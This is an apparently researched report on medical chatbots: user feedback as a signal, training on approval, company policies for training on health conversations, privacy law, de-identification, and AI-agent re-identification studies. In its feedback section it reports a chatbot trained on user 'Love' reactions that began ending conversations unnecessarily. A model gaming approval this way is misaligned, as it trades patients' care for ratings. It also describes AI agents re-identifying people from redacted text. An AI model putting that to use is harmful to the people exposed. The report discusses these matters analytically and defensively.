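Figures on users' reactions to medical chatbots are scarce, but *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* reports some for a set of rheumatology chatbots. Users rated 42.5% of 6,291 answers, an unusually high share, and liked 92.9% of those they rated. They gave "insufficient" as the reason for 125 of the 190 dislikes. Some of the comments read as if professionals had written them, such as a request for a paragraph on MRI versus CT. An operator can use the dislikes to find answers that leave too much out, but can learn very little from the likes because nearly every rated answer got one.

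### Does user feedback improve a model?

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looked for feedback in users' messages from two large public collections of chatbot conversations. In the 109 conversations labelled by hand, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, with users rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, supplying a correction or asking for missing detail. Praise was rare, and some of it came from people who had just got the model to produce harmful material.

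The researchers then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had a stronger model rewrite answers that had drawn a complaint, using either the original question alone or both the question and the complaint, and fine-tuned small models on the results. With one collection, including the complaints raised the score of a model called Vicuna from 6.38 to 6.86 on MT-Bench, a test of 80 short questions. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, including them lowered the score from 27.97 to 23.38. Liu and colleagues concluded that user feedback is a noisy signal.

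A language model had marked both tests, however, and Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such markers are the problem. They began with strong answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic. A model planted an error in each answer in four different ways, for example by deleting a crucial detail or reversing a condition, which gave 2,000 damaged answers. Two models then tried to repair them, with or without a simulated user message explaining the fix. The larger was the same model that had planted the errors, and the smaller was a different one. The team repeated the test on 1,000 cases from real chats. These are the shares of problems repaired:

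| Cases and repairing model | Without feedback | With feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real chats, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real chats, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

Even a message saying only that something was wrong, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys, raised the larger model's rate on planted errors to 89.7%.

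Don-Yehiya and colleagues next took the cases where only the repair made with feedback had worked, and asked an AI judge to choose between the two versions. In the real chats, the judge picked the answer repaired with feedback 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. It tended to pick changes of style over changes of substance. An operator relying on such a judge could conclude that users' complaints were worthless even though using them had fixed the answers.

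This is good evidence that complaints carry information, but it is weaker for medicine than the table suggests. The simulated user was always right, because the same model that planted the error also wrote the complaint. In the real chats, a repair counted as successful if it did what the user asked, and a patient can ask for something wrong. People who checked a sample of those judgments of success agreed with them only weakly (kappa 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

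Neither paper tested medical advice. Both drew on general conversations, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues repaired individual answers without training a model on the feedback. The findings may therefore be compatible, because a complaint can help fix the answer it concerns without helping the next person who asks. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had to discard about half of the real feedback because it applied only to the user who gave it, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. A patient's message that she is allergic to penicillin is vital in her conversation, but a model shouldn't learn from it to avoid penicillin for everyone.

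Training a chatbot directly on user approval can also teach it bad habits. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live test of a general chatbot trained to earn "Love" reactions. A moderately trained version got 9.7% more of them and a heavily trained one 28% more, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The heavily trained version also began to end conversations unnecessarily. A pharmacy assistant with that habit might end a conversation before asking what else the patient takes. Empathy ratings are also an unreliable guide to safety. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of earlier studies, found that higher ratings sometimes went with poorer agreement with medical consensus and more potential for harm.

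### Why not use the patient's health instead?

An alternative is to check whether the patient got better. In the lisinopril example, the woman wrote ten days later that she had stopped the pills and her cough had eased. But her blood pressure is probably rising again, and she can't feel it. Her note also doesn't show whether the assistant was responsible, since she may have stopped the pills against its advice.

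A stroke caused by untreated high blood pressure may happen years after the advice, when the operator has replaced the model many times. The chatbot company usually won't have the hospital's record of the stroke, and the patient's doctor may not know that a chatbot was involved. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, 90 of 115 respondents had never discussed AI-generated information with a health professional.

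Even complete records of patients' outcomes would be hard to interpret. Most colds clear up whatever the assistant says, while people it correctly sends to hospital have worse outcomes than people it tells to rest. A reward based on raw outcomes would therefore penalize good emergency advice. An operator can avoid this problem by randomly assigning similar patients to two versions of the assistant and comparing the results, but serious harm is rare, so the comparison needs many patients. Suppose one version leads to a hospital admission in 1 of every 1,000 patients and the other in 2. By the standard calculation, an operator would need about 23,500 patients on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and all of them would need linked hospital records.

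Satisfaction is quicker to measure but, like a purchase, is only a proxy for whether the advice was right. In the field experiment in *Directional AI Advice*, 83.3% of patients with chatbot access were very satisfied with their doctor's visit, compared with about 86% of those without it. The chatbot may have led patients to expect more explanation from the doctor, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean worse care. The survey also covered only a selected group of patients.

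### What filtering by approval achieves

Suppose an operator has 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and wants to train only on the answers patients approved. Patients approve 80% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones. These rates are invented, but the gap between them is similar to the one Shekar and colleagues found.

The operator keeps 760 right answers and, on average, 37.5 wrong ones, so the error rate falls from 5% to about 4.7% (37.5 / 797.5). The filter discards 190 right answers to remove 12 or 13 wrong ones.

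The filter's effect depends on the ratio between the two approval rates. The odds that a kept answer is wrong equal the original odds multiplied by 0.75 / 0.80, which is close to 1. With the rates from Shekar and colleagues (87% and 95%), the error rate falls to 4.6%. With those from Denecke and Gabarron (23% and 75%), it falls to 1.6%, which would be well worth having. The filter relies on patients noticing errors, so most of the errors left are ones they can't detect.

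Now add a clinician who reads some of the approved answers and removes the wrong ones. The table assumes that each answer takes five minutes, that an hour costs $100 and that the clinician never makes a mistake:

| Method | Answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Error rate | Clinician time | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | none | none |
| Patient approval | 798 | 38 | 4.7% | none | none |
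| Approval, then review of 200 | 788 | 28 | 3.6% | 17 hours | $1,700 |
| Approval, then review of all | 760 | 0 | 0% | 66 hours | $6,600 |

At this rate, reviewing a million approved answers would take about 83,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for more than 40 clinicians, so most operators will have to review only a sample.

Besides allowing the operator to correct the nine or so errors in it, a sample gives a rough estimate of the error rate among approved answers, here between 2% and 8%. It can also reveal a pattern. If four of the nine errors involve a cough in someone taking an ACE inhibitor, the operator can search every log for that combination and correct the other wrong answers. Reading the disapproved answers instead would help only a little, since 1 in 16 of them is wrong, compared with 1 in 20 of all answers.

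Clinicians make mistakes too. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators with different levels of expertise read the same 70 chatbot answers about drug treatment. One found factual errors in 33% of them, another in 46% and the most expert in 56%. Wrong advice can also persuade clinicians to abandon a correct view. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians who answered questions first alone and then with AI advice. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time. The rate was 35% when the wrong advice came with a supporting citation and 92% when it didn't.

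Checking a logged answer is a different task, but if reviewers caught only 65% of the errors in the sample of 200, the error rate in the example would be 4.0% instead of 3.6%. A second reviewer would catch some of the errors the first one missed, but would double the cost of review.

An AI judge would be much cheaper, but it may reach the same verdict as a clinician for a different reason. In an example from *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), a clinician and an AI judge both rated an answer incomplete. The clinician's reason was that it didn't warn about weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen. The judge's reason was that it lacked advice on when to seek help and on conditions such as preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. An operator that compared only the verdicts would record agreement. If it then had the judge rewrite the answer, the new version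 could still lack the warning about the weights.

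## Which health conversations are used for training, and who decides?

When a woman asks a consumer chatbot about her cough, the company's terms and a setting in her account determine whether the company may train on the conversation. If she asks her hospital's own assistant, the hospital decides through its contract with the vendor. In both cases, the decision has usually been made before she types anything, and whoever made it can change it later.

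### What the main products allow

Most consumer chatbots train on users' chats by default. In 2025 Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford examined the privacy policies of six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026), they found that all six have this default and that some keep the data indefinitely. Some ways to opt out were clearer and worked better than others.

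Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the use of conversations for training as the user's choice. New users select a preference when they sign up, and existing users had to select one by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude.

Products built for health data started out stricter. *The Health AI Agent Rush* (2026), by Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, compares five that launched in the United States between January and March 2026. In the table below, the entries for ChatGPT and Claude come mainly from the companies' current pages, including OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* The rest come from Christakis's two studies, and the companies may have changed their terms since then.

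| Product | Does the company train on conversations? | How long does it keep them? | Can its staff read them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (December 2026) | Yes, unless the user turns it off | Until the user deletes them; temporary chats up to 30 days | Yes, including to improve the model unless the user opts out |
| Claude (current terms) | Yes, if the user allows it | Up to 5 years for training if allowed; deleted chats go within 30 days | Yes |
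| Gemini (February 2026) | Yes, by default | Up to 3 years after deletion if a person has reviewed them | Yes, and the app warns users |
| Copilot Health (March 2026) | No | Not specified | Not specified |
| Amazon Health AI (March 2026) | On "abstracted patterns" without identifying details | Not specified | Amazon mentions strict access controls |
| Perplexity Health (March 2026) | No | Raw connected data only when needed, not permanently | Not specified |

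According to Christakis, all five health products come with a promise not to train on health data. Amazon's promise is weaker than the others because an "abstracted pattern" could be anything from a general observation, such as that people on ACE inhibitors often ask about coughs, to something close to a conversation with the name removed.

In a shorter article of the same title (2026), Christakis points out that a company can keep a promise not to train on users' data and still use the data for product analytics, quality improvement and statistics. Microsoft's count of health questions on Copilot was one such use.

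Companies are least clear about staff access to conversations. OpenAI limits access to authorised people who need it and logs every instance. But its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* also asks users not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want anyone to review or use. This advice is strange because OpenAI also invites people to connect their medical records.

Rating a response can override a user's choice to opt out of training. If a ChatGPT user has turned training off but then presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic also treats a rating as a separate route into training. It removes the link to the user's ID, stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* So if a patient gives a thumbs-up to an answer about her cough, the company may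 also train on what she wrote about her kidneys earlier in the same conversation. Christakis recommends that companies stop feedback from overriding an account-wide choice.

Anthropic has another exception for conversations it flags for safety review. It may use them to train the models its safeguards team relies on, whatever the user chose. It can keep them for up to two years.

Organisations get the opposite default. OpenAI doesn't train on content from ChatGPT for Healthcare, the version it sells to hospitals, unless the organisation opts in. Anthropic's consumer terms don't apply to its commercial customers. Its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes the commercial customer as the controller, the party that, in data protection law, decides why and how to use personal data. A patient who wants to know what happens to her conversation with a hospital's assistant therefore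 has to ask the hospital.

### How OpenAI's promise changed

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, it promised not to train its foundation models on conversations in Health, which was then a separate space inside ChatGPT with its own memory and files. The promise covered everything a user wrote there, even if they had connected no records. OpenAI's help article *What is ChatGPT Health?* still included this promise in early June.

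On 23 July OpenAI opened health features to US users throughout ChatGPT. Its promise not to train on health conversations now depended on the data they used rather than where in ChatGPT the user typed. OpenAI would not train on connected medical records or Apple Health data, or on conversations that used them, whatever the user's training setting. Other health conversations followed that setting. Someone who only described her symptoms therefore had less protection than under the January promise, although OpenAI kept earlier Health chats in a project with their old controls.

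The larger change came on 19 November, when OpenAI updated its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026). The notice still rules out training foundation models on synced records, but OpenAI may now use conversations that refer to those records, and content derived from them, to improve its models if the user's settings allow it. OpenAI says it wants to make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant".

OpenAI probably changed the wording between 3 and 19 November. On 3 November, the help page *Health in ChatGPT* still had the July promise, including the statement that the user's setting makes no difference. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list no such change up to 30 October. A help page can lag behind a legal notice, so these dates aren't conclusive. By 1 December, OpenAI had rewritten the help page to match the notice. The July announcement still has the old promise, so anyone who finds that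 page through a search will get the wrong impression.

To see what the new terms exclude, suppose the woman on lisinopril has connected her hospital records, which include a recent potassium result of 5.6. That is above the usual range, and ACE inhibitors such as lisinopril can raise potassium. She types, "My potassium was 5.6 and I take lisinopril. Is that dangerous?" ChatGPT finds an earlier result in her records and replies that her potassium has risen from 4.8 in the spring. It tells her to contact her prescriber promptly.

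OpenAI doesn't train on the synced lab report, but if her training setting is on, it may train on her message and ChatGPT's reply. The training data could then include the new result, which she typed, and the spring result, which ChatGPT repeated. OpenAI still excludes the rest of her chart, which could run to hundreds of pages. If she disconnects her records, OpenAI deletes the synced copy within 30 days, but both results stay in her chat history until she deletes the conversation.

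To keep the conversation out of training, she can turn off "Improve the model for everyone" under Data controls in her settings, or use a temporary chat. She should also avoid rating the answer, because OpenAI's rule on feedback lists no exception for health conversations.

Anthropic similarly doesn't train on raw content from connected services, but it may train on anything copied directly into the chat. When it introduced connections to health records in January 2026, it promised more broadly not to train models on users' health data. It isn't clear whether that promise covers a potassium result that a user types herself after allowing training on her chats.

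### Who can lawfully give permission?

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, binds health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle patient data for them, but it doesn't cover consumer chatbots. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, warned that sharing records with ChatGPT Health would remove their HIPAA protection (EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026)). This applies only to the copy that the patient sends to OpenAI, since HIPAA still protects the hospital's own copy.

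HIPAA lets a hospital use patient records for its own operations, including quality improvement, without asking each patient. An outside vendor needs a contract called a business associate agreement and may use the data only as the contract and the law allow. A hospital could therefore have its vendor search the logs for bad answers about ACE inhibitors and correct the hospital's assistant.

Training a model that the vendor also sells to other hospitals is harder to justify, because it mainly serves the vendor's business. The vendor would usually need written authorisation from each patient, or de-identified data. It may de-identify the records for its own purposes only if the contract permits it. One clause can therefore determine what happens to the conversations of thousands of patients, who will probably never read it.

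Geoghegan also argued that OpenAI can change its terms at any time, which the November change supports. Her claim that only OpenAI's own promises bind it is overstated. Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in 2024, covers much of the health data that HIPAA doesn't. Under the act, a company needs a person's consent to process such data beyond what is necessary to provide the service they requested. Consent must be a clear, affirmative act, and accepting general terms of use isn't enough.

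A company can answer a question about a cough without training a future model on it, so a training setting that is on by default looks hard to defend under this law. The company might respond that it de-identifies conversations before training on them, and the Act doesn't cover de-identified data. OpenAI acknowledges in its notice that the Washington law and a similar one in Nevada may apply to Health in ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy*, written for residents of Washington and states with similar laws, lists improving its services among its uses of health data, but only "in an aggregated form". The policy overrides Anthropic's general privacy policy where the two conflict, so those residents may have more protection than other users.

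The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In February 2024, it warned that a company may break the law if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. In 2023, it brought a case against the genetic-testing company 1Health, partly because the company had loosened its privacy policy for data it already held.

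OpenAI publicly disclosed its change in a dated notice and left users a setting. If a user connected her records in August because OpenAI had promised not to train on conversations that used them, training on her August conversation now without asking her would be much closer to what the FTC warned about. OpenAI doesn't specify in the notice whether the new terms cover older conversations. It says only that it "may" tell users about material changes by email or notification.

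Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans companies from processing data about someone's health unless they have an ordinary legal basis and also meet one of a short list of extra conditions. The most obvious condition for a chatbot company is explicit consent, and a setting that is on by default doesn't count. Other conditions cover care by professionals bound to secrecy, public health, and scientific research with legal safeguards. A company's legitimate interest in improving its product can serve as the ordinary legal basis, but it doesn't satisfy the extra condition.

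None of the five health products was available in the EU in March 2026. Christakis attributes this mainly to their connection to users' medical records, which triggers the GDPR's rules on health data and possibly separate rules on medical devices and high-risk AI. He argues that the companies could have offered Europeans the privacy protections without connecting the records. Instead, Europeans who ask about their health use the ordinary chatbots, where training on conversations is on by default.

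All these rules work worst when the user isn't the patient. If the woman's daughter describes her mother's cough, medicines and kidney test, the daughter's account setting determines whether the company can train on this information. Her mother may not know that the conversation took place. OpenAI intends users to connect only their own records and suggests using a separate account or project for someone else's information, but neither measure involves asking that person for permission.

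### Consent, defaults and duty

Opt-in consent fits the Washington and European rules best. People describe their symptoms to get help, so it seems fair to ask before using their words for training. But many people agree to things they don't understand. According to Christakis, a study by Julia Ive and colleagues found that 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of chatbots' privacy risks. Someone who agreed when signing up to plan a holiday may also feel differently after a cancer diagnosis.

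Poor understanding is an even bigger problem for opt-out with notice, since people can't turn off a setting they don't know about. The advantage of opt-out is that the company gets far more conversations, including those of people who don't mind but would never look for a setting. People who object can opt out, but only of future training. Anthropic, for instance, stops using a person's chats in new training runs after they opt out, but the chats remain part of runs already in progress and models already trained.

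Ruth Faden, Nancy Kass and other ethicists went further in 2013, arguing that patients have some obligation to help improve care for others because they benefit from what medicine learned from earlier patients. This argument is persuasive when a public health service studies its own records and shares the results, but much less so when a company keeps the improved model to itself and sells access to it.

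Christakis contrasts the private health products with the European Health Data Space, an EU system for reusing health records. Researchers using that system must apply to a public body for a permit, which covers a specific purpose. A chatbot company could draw similar conclusions from its users' data without applying to anyone. A duty to contribute would be easier to accept if companies faced comparable oversight.

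Christakis proposes a "sealed mode", a clearly labelled option for sensitive conversations. The company wouldn't train on these conversations or use them for advertising. It would delete them on a strict schedule, let as few staff as possible read them and keep memories from them separate. Encryption would also limit the company's ability to read them, which would protect users even if the company later changed its terms or a court ordered it to hand over its logs. One court has already ordered OpenAI to hand over millions of ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case.

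None of the five health products met this standard in March. ChatGPT Health came closest because it had a separate space and a promise not to train, but OpenAI has since dropped both for new conversations. In March, Christakis asked whether companies would keep their launch promises once they needed to earn money from these products. OpenAI's promise not to train lasted about ten months, though the company said it made the change to improve health answers, and it still rules out using synced records to target advertising.

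Another problem with sealed mode is that many people would probably forget to switch to it. Early testers of ChatGPT Health mostly asked their health questions outside its dedicated space, even though OpenAI suggested moving there. A company could use software to detect and seal health questions automatically, but the software would miss some, such as a recipe request that mentions kidney disease in passing.

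### What a model loses without these conversations

The main objection to sealing health conversations, or to relying on opt-in consent, is that the company would know less about how its model responds to real patients, whose questions differ from those in test sets. If nobody can study these conversations, a dangerous pattern in the model's answers could last longer and could hurt the same people whose privacy the rule protects.

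The people who refuse may also differ from those who agree. Someone with HIV or a psychiatric diagnosis has more to lose from a leak than someone with hay fever. Suppose an operator has 100,000 health conversations, 2,000 of them about psychiatric medicines, and that a certain error occurs in 1 of every 100 of those 2,000. The refusal and consent rates below are invented:

| Rule | Conversations about psychiatric medicines | Share of all usable conversations | Expected cases of the error |
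| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The operator uses everything | 2,000 | 2.0% | 20 |
| Opt-out: 60% of these patients refuse, 20% of others | 800 | 1.0% | 8 |
| Opt-in: 3% of these patients agree, 10% of others | 60 | 0.6% | fewer than 1 |

The operator would probably still notice the error under opt-out, but would probably never see it under opt-in. Weighting the remaining 60 conversations more heavily in training would correct their share but couldn't reveal an error that none of them contains. Nobody outside the companies can say how realistic these rates are without figures on who opts out.

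This objection is stronger for testing than for training. Clinicians need to read perhaps a few thousand conversations to find the error, and the operator can then delete them. Training may require far more, and removing one person's data from a finished model is much harder than deleting a file. An operator could therefore leave health conversations out of training by default and separately ask people on psychiatric medicines to let clinicians review theirs, perhaps for payment. At the error rate above, the operator would need about 300 such conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

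Most current settings don't let a patient allow a clinician to check her conversation while refusing to let the company train on it. ChatGPT's main control, for example, covers model improvement as a whole. Christakis recommends separate controls for analytics, safety and training, which might lead some people who now refuse everything to agree to clinician review.

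## Does removing names make a medical conversation anonymous?

Many of the rules on health conversations stop applying once an operator removes the identifying details. Under US law, removing a fixed list of details is often enough, while under EU law the test is whether anyone could still identify the patient. A long conversation can meet the US standard but not the EU one, because an illness, a job and a family event may together identify one person even without a name.

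### HIPAA's two routes

HIPAA gives hospitals, insurers and their vendors two ways to de-identify a record. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains both in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012). The first, Safe Harbor, requires removing 18 kinds of identifier for the patient and for the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.

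Suppose the woman on lisinopril had told her hospital's assistant a little more about herself. Safe Harbor would treat her log roughly like this:

| Detail in the log | Under Safe Harbor |
| --- | --- |
| Her name, email address and account number | Must go |
| The dates of the chat and her kidney test | Only the year can stay |
| Her town | Must go |
| Her age, 58 | Can stay (ages over 89 become "90 or older") |
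| Lisinopril, the cough, the kidney result | Can stay |
| "I drive the school bus" | Can stay, unless the hospital knows it identifies her |
| "My daughter is getting married in June" | The month must go, but the wedding can stay |

Recognisable identifiers must be removed from free text as well as from labelled fields. In one of HHS's examples, a hospital must delete a remark that the patient is executive vice president of the state university. It can keep "Newark, NJ" if nobody can tell what the place refers to.

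Safe Harbor's "actual knowledge" condition is narrow. Reading studies on re-identification (linking a de-identified record back to the person it describes) doesn't by itself give an organisation actual knowledge, so a hospital could know all the research described below and still satisfy Safe Harbor.

The second route is Expert Determination. A qualified expert must determine and document that there is only a very small risk that the expected recipient could identify anyone, even using other reasonably available information. HHS sets no number for "very small". Some experts put an expiry date on their findings because technology and public information change. This route suits conversations better because the expert can consider the whole conversation, but the result depends heavily on who the expert is and who will receive the data.

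HHS acknowledges that some risk of re-identification remains after either of HIPAA's de-identification methods. HIPAA nevertheless stops restricting the data, and the hospital can share it without a contract that forbids re-identification.

### The EU test

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explains how to test for anonymity in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The chance that someone could identify a person by means reasonably likely to be used doesn't have to be zero, but it must be insignificant in practice. The EDPB proposes three checks:

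- Does any person's record contain a unique combination of details?
- Could someone link a record to other data about the same person?
- Could someone use the data to infer something specific about a person in it?

If the answer to all three is no, the organisation can treat the data as anonymous. Otherwise, it has to investigate further. Long conversations will nearly always fail the first check, because hardly any two patients tell the same story. One identifiable patient is enough to make a whole dataset personal data, unless the organisation handles that patient's record separately.

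The same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The EU's highest court ruled on this in September 2025 in EDPS v SRB, a case that arose from the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular (Court of Justice of the EU, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept*, 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes and sent comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that coded data isn't automatically personal for a recipient who can't reasonably identify the people in it. But the SRB's duty to tell commenters who would receive their comments didn't depend on whether Deloitte could identify them, because the SRB itself knew who they were.

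Coded chats that a hospital sends to an independent research institute could therefore be anonymous for the institute but still personal data for the hospital. They remain personal data for a vendor that processes them on the hospital's behalf, because the EDPB judges the vendor's data from the hospital's position. A company that strips names from its own logs but keeps the originals still has to follow the GDPR if it can match the two. Anonymising health data also requires its own legal basis, so a company can't avoid the consent rules by anonymising the data first.

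In December 2024, the EDPB applied similar reasoning to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of obtaining a person's data from it, whether through a deliberate attack or ordinary questions, is insignificant.

These rules may still change. According to the National Law Review, the European Commission proposed a new definition of personal data after the SRB ruling, and the EU's data protection bodies objected in February 2026. In October the Council, which represents the member states, decided to keep the existing definition and add standards for coded data, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament. The EDPB's guidelines were open for comment until 30 October.

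### How a few details single someone out

Suppose a patient lives in a city of 1,000,000 people and mentions a rare condition, her approximate age and her job:

| Detail | Share of people it fits | Expected number left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lives in the city | everyone | 1,000,000 |
| Has the condition | 1 in 20,000 | 50 |
| Is in her age band | 1 in 7 | about 7 |
| Does her job | 1 in 100 | about 0.07 |

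We already know the patient matches all three details, so the last figure means we would expect only 0.07 other people in the city to match them. There is about a 93% chance that nobody else does.

Multiplying the shares assumes that the three details are independent, which is often false. If the condition is a lung disease caused by her work, perhaps 1 in 5 of the seven people in her age band do that job, which leaves one or two people. If the condition stops most people from working, there will be even fewer matches than the table shows.

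A patient with a common illness is harder to identify, but a few other details can still narrow the search to a handful of people. Suppose 1 in 20 people in the same city of one million take lisinopril. That is 50,000 people, about 25,000 of them women. If 1 in 80 of those women is 58, about 310 remain, and if 1 in 100 of those has the patient's job, about three remain. The real number is probably higher, because people her age take blood-pressure drugs more often than younger people do. But if she also mentions her daughter's wedding, that might be enough to single her out.

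A record that matches only her doesn't by itself reveal her name. HHS points out that someone also needs a source that contains names and a way to connect it to the record. A voter list may give her age and address, but not her prescriptions. But her colleagues may already know about the job, the cough and the wedding.

News stories can also supply the names. Hospital discharge data from Washington State included the hospital, diagnosis and doctor but no patient names or addresses. Earlier researchers used news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to a single record each, according to *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026).

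### How well software removes identifiers

Palacios and colleagues tested tools for removing identifiers on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas. Human annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. The best general language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 96% of them, while two purpose-built tools found 76% and 80%. One of those tools normally gets a list of each patient's known details, which the researchers withheld to make the comparison equal. The language model still missed 211 identifiers, about two per note.

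Of those 211, 61 were local details such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital or the name of a building. When the researchers listed the main kinds of local detail in the model's instructions, it missed only 13 of the 61. An operator that knows its own abbreviations can probably fix many such errors easily.

The human annotators had missed local details too. The language models removed 414 items that weren't in the answer key, and the scoring counted these as errors. An expert reviewed 49 of them, drawn from the ten notes with the most disagreement, and found that all were real identifiers. Nobody knows how many identifiers both the annotators and the models missed, so the 96% figure may be too high or too low.

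Place names are especially hard for models to find. In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) tested four large models on 1,381 varied notes from Stanford, and none found more than 66% of the places. Models that work well on one hospital's notes also don't always work well on another's. A small model trained on Stanford notes found 79% of hospital names in the Stanford test set but only 39% in an older, widely used collection.

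In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, Burkin (2026) ran a language model alongside other detectors on a single workstation, so that no text had to leave the hospital. The most thorough version found 98.9% of the identifiers in nursing notes and 95.3% in discharge summaries, but nearly half of the items it removed from the nursing notes weren't identifiers. A more selective version found 96.5%, and about 17% of its removals were wrong. When Burkin had the language model check its own findings, it wrongly rejected about a quarter of the real identifiers.

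### Why patient chats are harder

These tests used clinicians' notes, apart from a set of short clinical search queries that a language model wrote for one of Burkin's tests. Clinical notes contain many identifiers with a recognisable form, such as dates, which made up 72% of the marked items in the Texas notes.

A patient might write "it started after we moved back to look after my brother, the week the mill closed". This contains no name, number or exact date, so a tool that removes every identifier on HIPAA's list could leave it unchanged. Yet anyone from the town could probably work out when the mill closed and which families had moved back. Patients also use nicknames, misspell place names and describe their relatives.

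The assistant's questions can draw out more of these details. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks about knee pain. The question reveals little, but if the assistant asks how the injury happened, the user may say when, where and during which activity. Training a medical assistant to ask better questions, as Alibaba did for its pharmacy service, may therefore make users easier to identify from its logs.

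### What re-identification studies have found

Linking a story to a name used to take a skilled investigator hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents with web access could do it from ordinary text. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their profiles to their real identities, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%), at a cost of a few dollars per attempt. When it gave a name, it was right 90% of the time.

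The team also used interviews in which an AI had asked scientists about their work. Anthropic had redacted parts of the transcripts before publishing them. Of 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two incorrectly, and it gave no name for the rest. The researchers had to judge the matches by hand and couldn't fully verify them.

Both samples probably overstate the risk to ordinary patients. The forum users had already chosen to reveal who they were, and Lermen and colleagues say these users' profiles were much easier to identify than most. The scientists described research they may have published under their own names. The woman on lisinopril has probably never published anything about her cough, and most patients write far less than a regular forum user.

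The transcripts are still closer to medical chats than forum posts are, because they record real people answering an AI's questions at length, with the obvious identifiers removed. Ko and colleagues used the same collection and confirmed six identities. They also gave an agent 30 real ChatGPT conversations with the direct identifiers masked, and it correctly named one person. This appears to be the published test closest to patient conversations, but the logs came from at most 12 people connected with the research team, so the result can't show how often patients would be identified.

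Ko and colleagues also tested the agent on search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006. They chose 40 histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, and excluded people who had searched for their own names. The agent identified ten people whom the researchers could confirm from public evidence. These were ordinary search engine users, so the danger isn't limited to people who publish research. Identifying someone from their search history also links them to any searches they made about illness or money.

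### Auditing a release with a simulated attack

An operator can try to re-identify its own data before it shares it. Huang, Haffari and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Privacy Auditing*, propose a method that produces a shortlist of possible people for each document. A pharmacy could apply it to chat logs like this:

1. It takes, say, 99 de-identified chats whose authors it knows, along with a list of candidates such as its customers.
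2. A simulated attacker gives every candidate a probability of being the author of each chat.
3. For each chat, the pharmacy adds up the probabilities from the top of the ranking down to the true author. If the top three candidates have 50%, 20% and 10%, and the author is third, the score is 80%.
4. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as its cutoff. Suppose this is also 80%.
5. For a new chat, it adds candidates to the shortlist from the top until the next one would push the total above 80%.

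On average, the shortlist will contain the true author at least 90% of the time. If the attacker gives one customer a 70% chance and another 10%, the shortlist has two people, and the pharmacy should withhold the chat or remove more detail. If the probabilities are spread almost evenly over 1,000 customers, the shortlist has about 800 people. The operator can set a minimum shortlist size in advance. Huang and colleagues cite a risk threshold of 0.09 from Ontario's privacy commissioner, which would correspond to a shortlist of about 11 people.

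The guarantee holds only for the simulated attacker and for chats like those in the first step. A stronger model, or a newspaper article that the simulation didn't include, could shrink the shortlist, so the operator has to repeat the audit when better models or new information become available. The true author also has to be among the candidates. If the customer list contains only account holders, the audit could miss a mother whose daughter typed the question.

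### The case for de-identification

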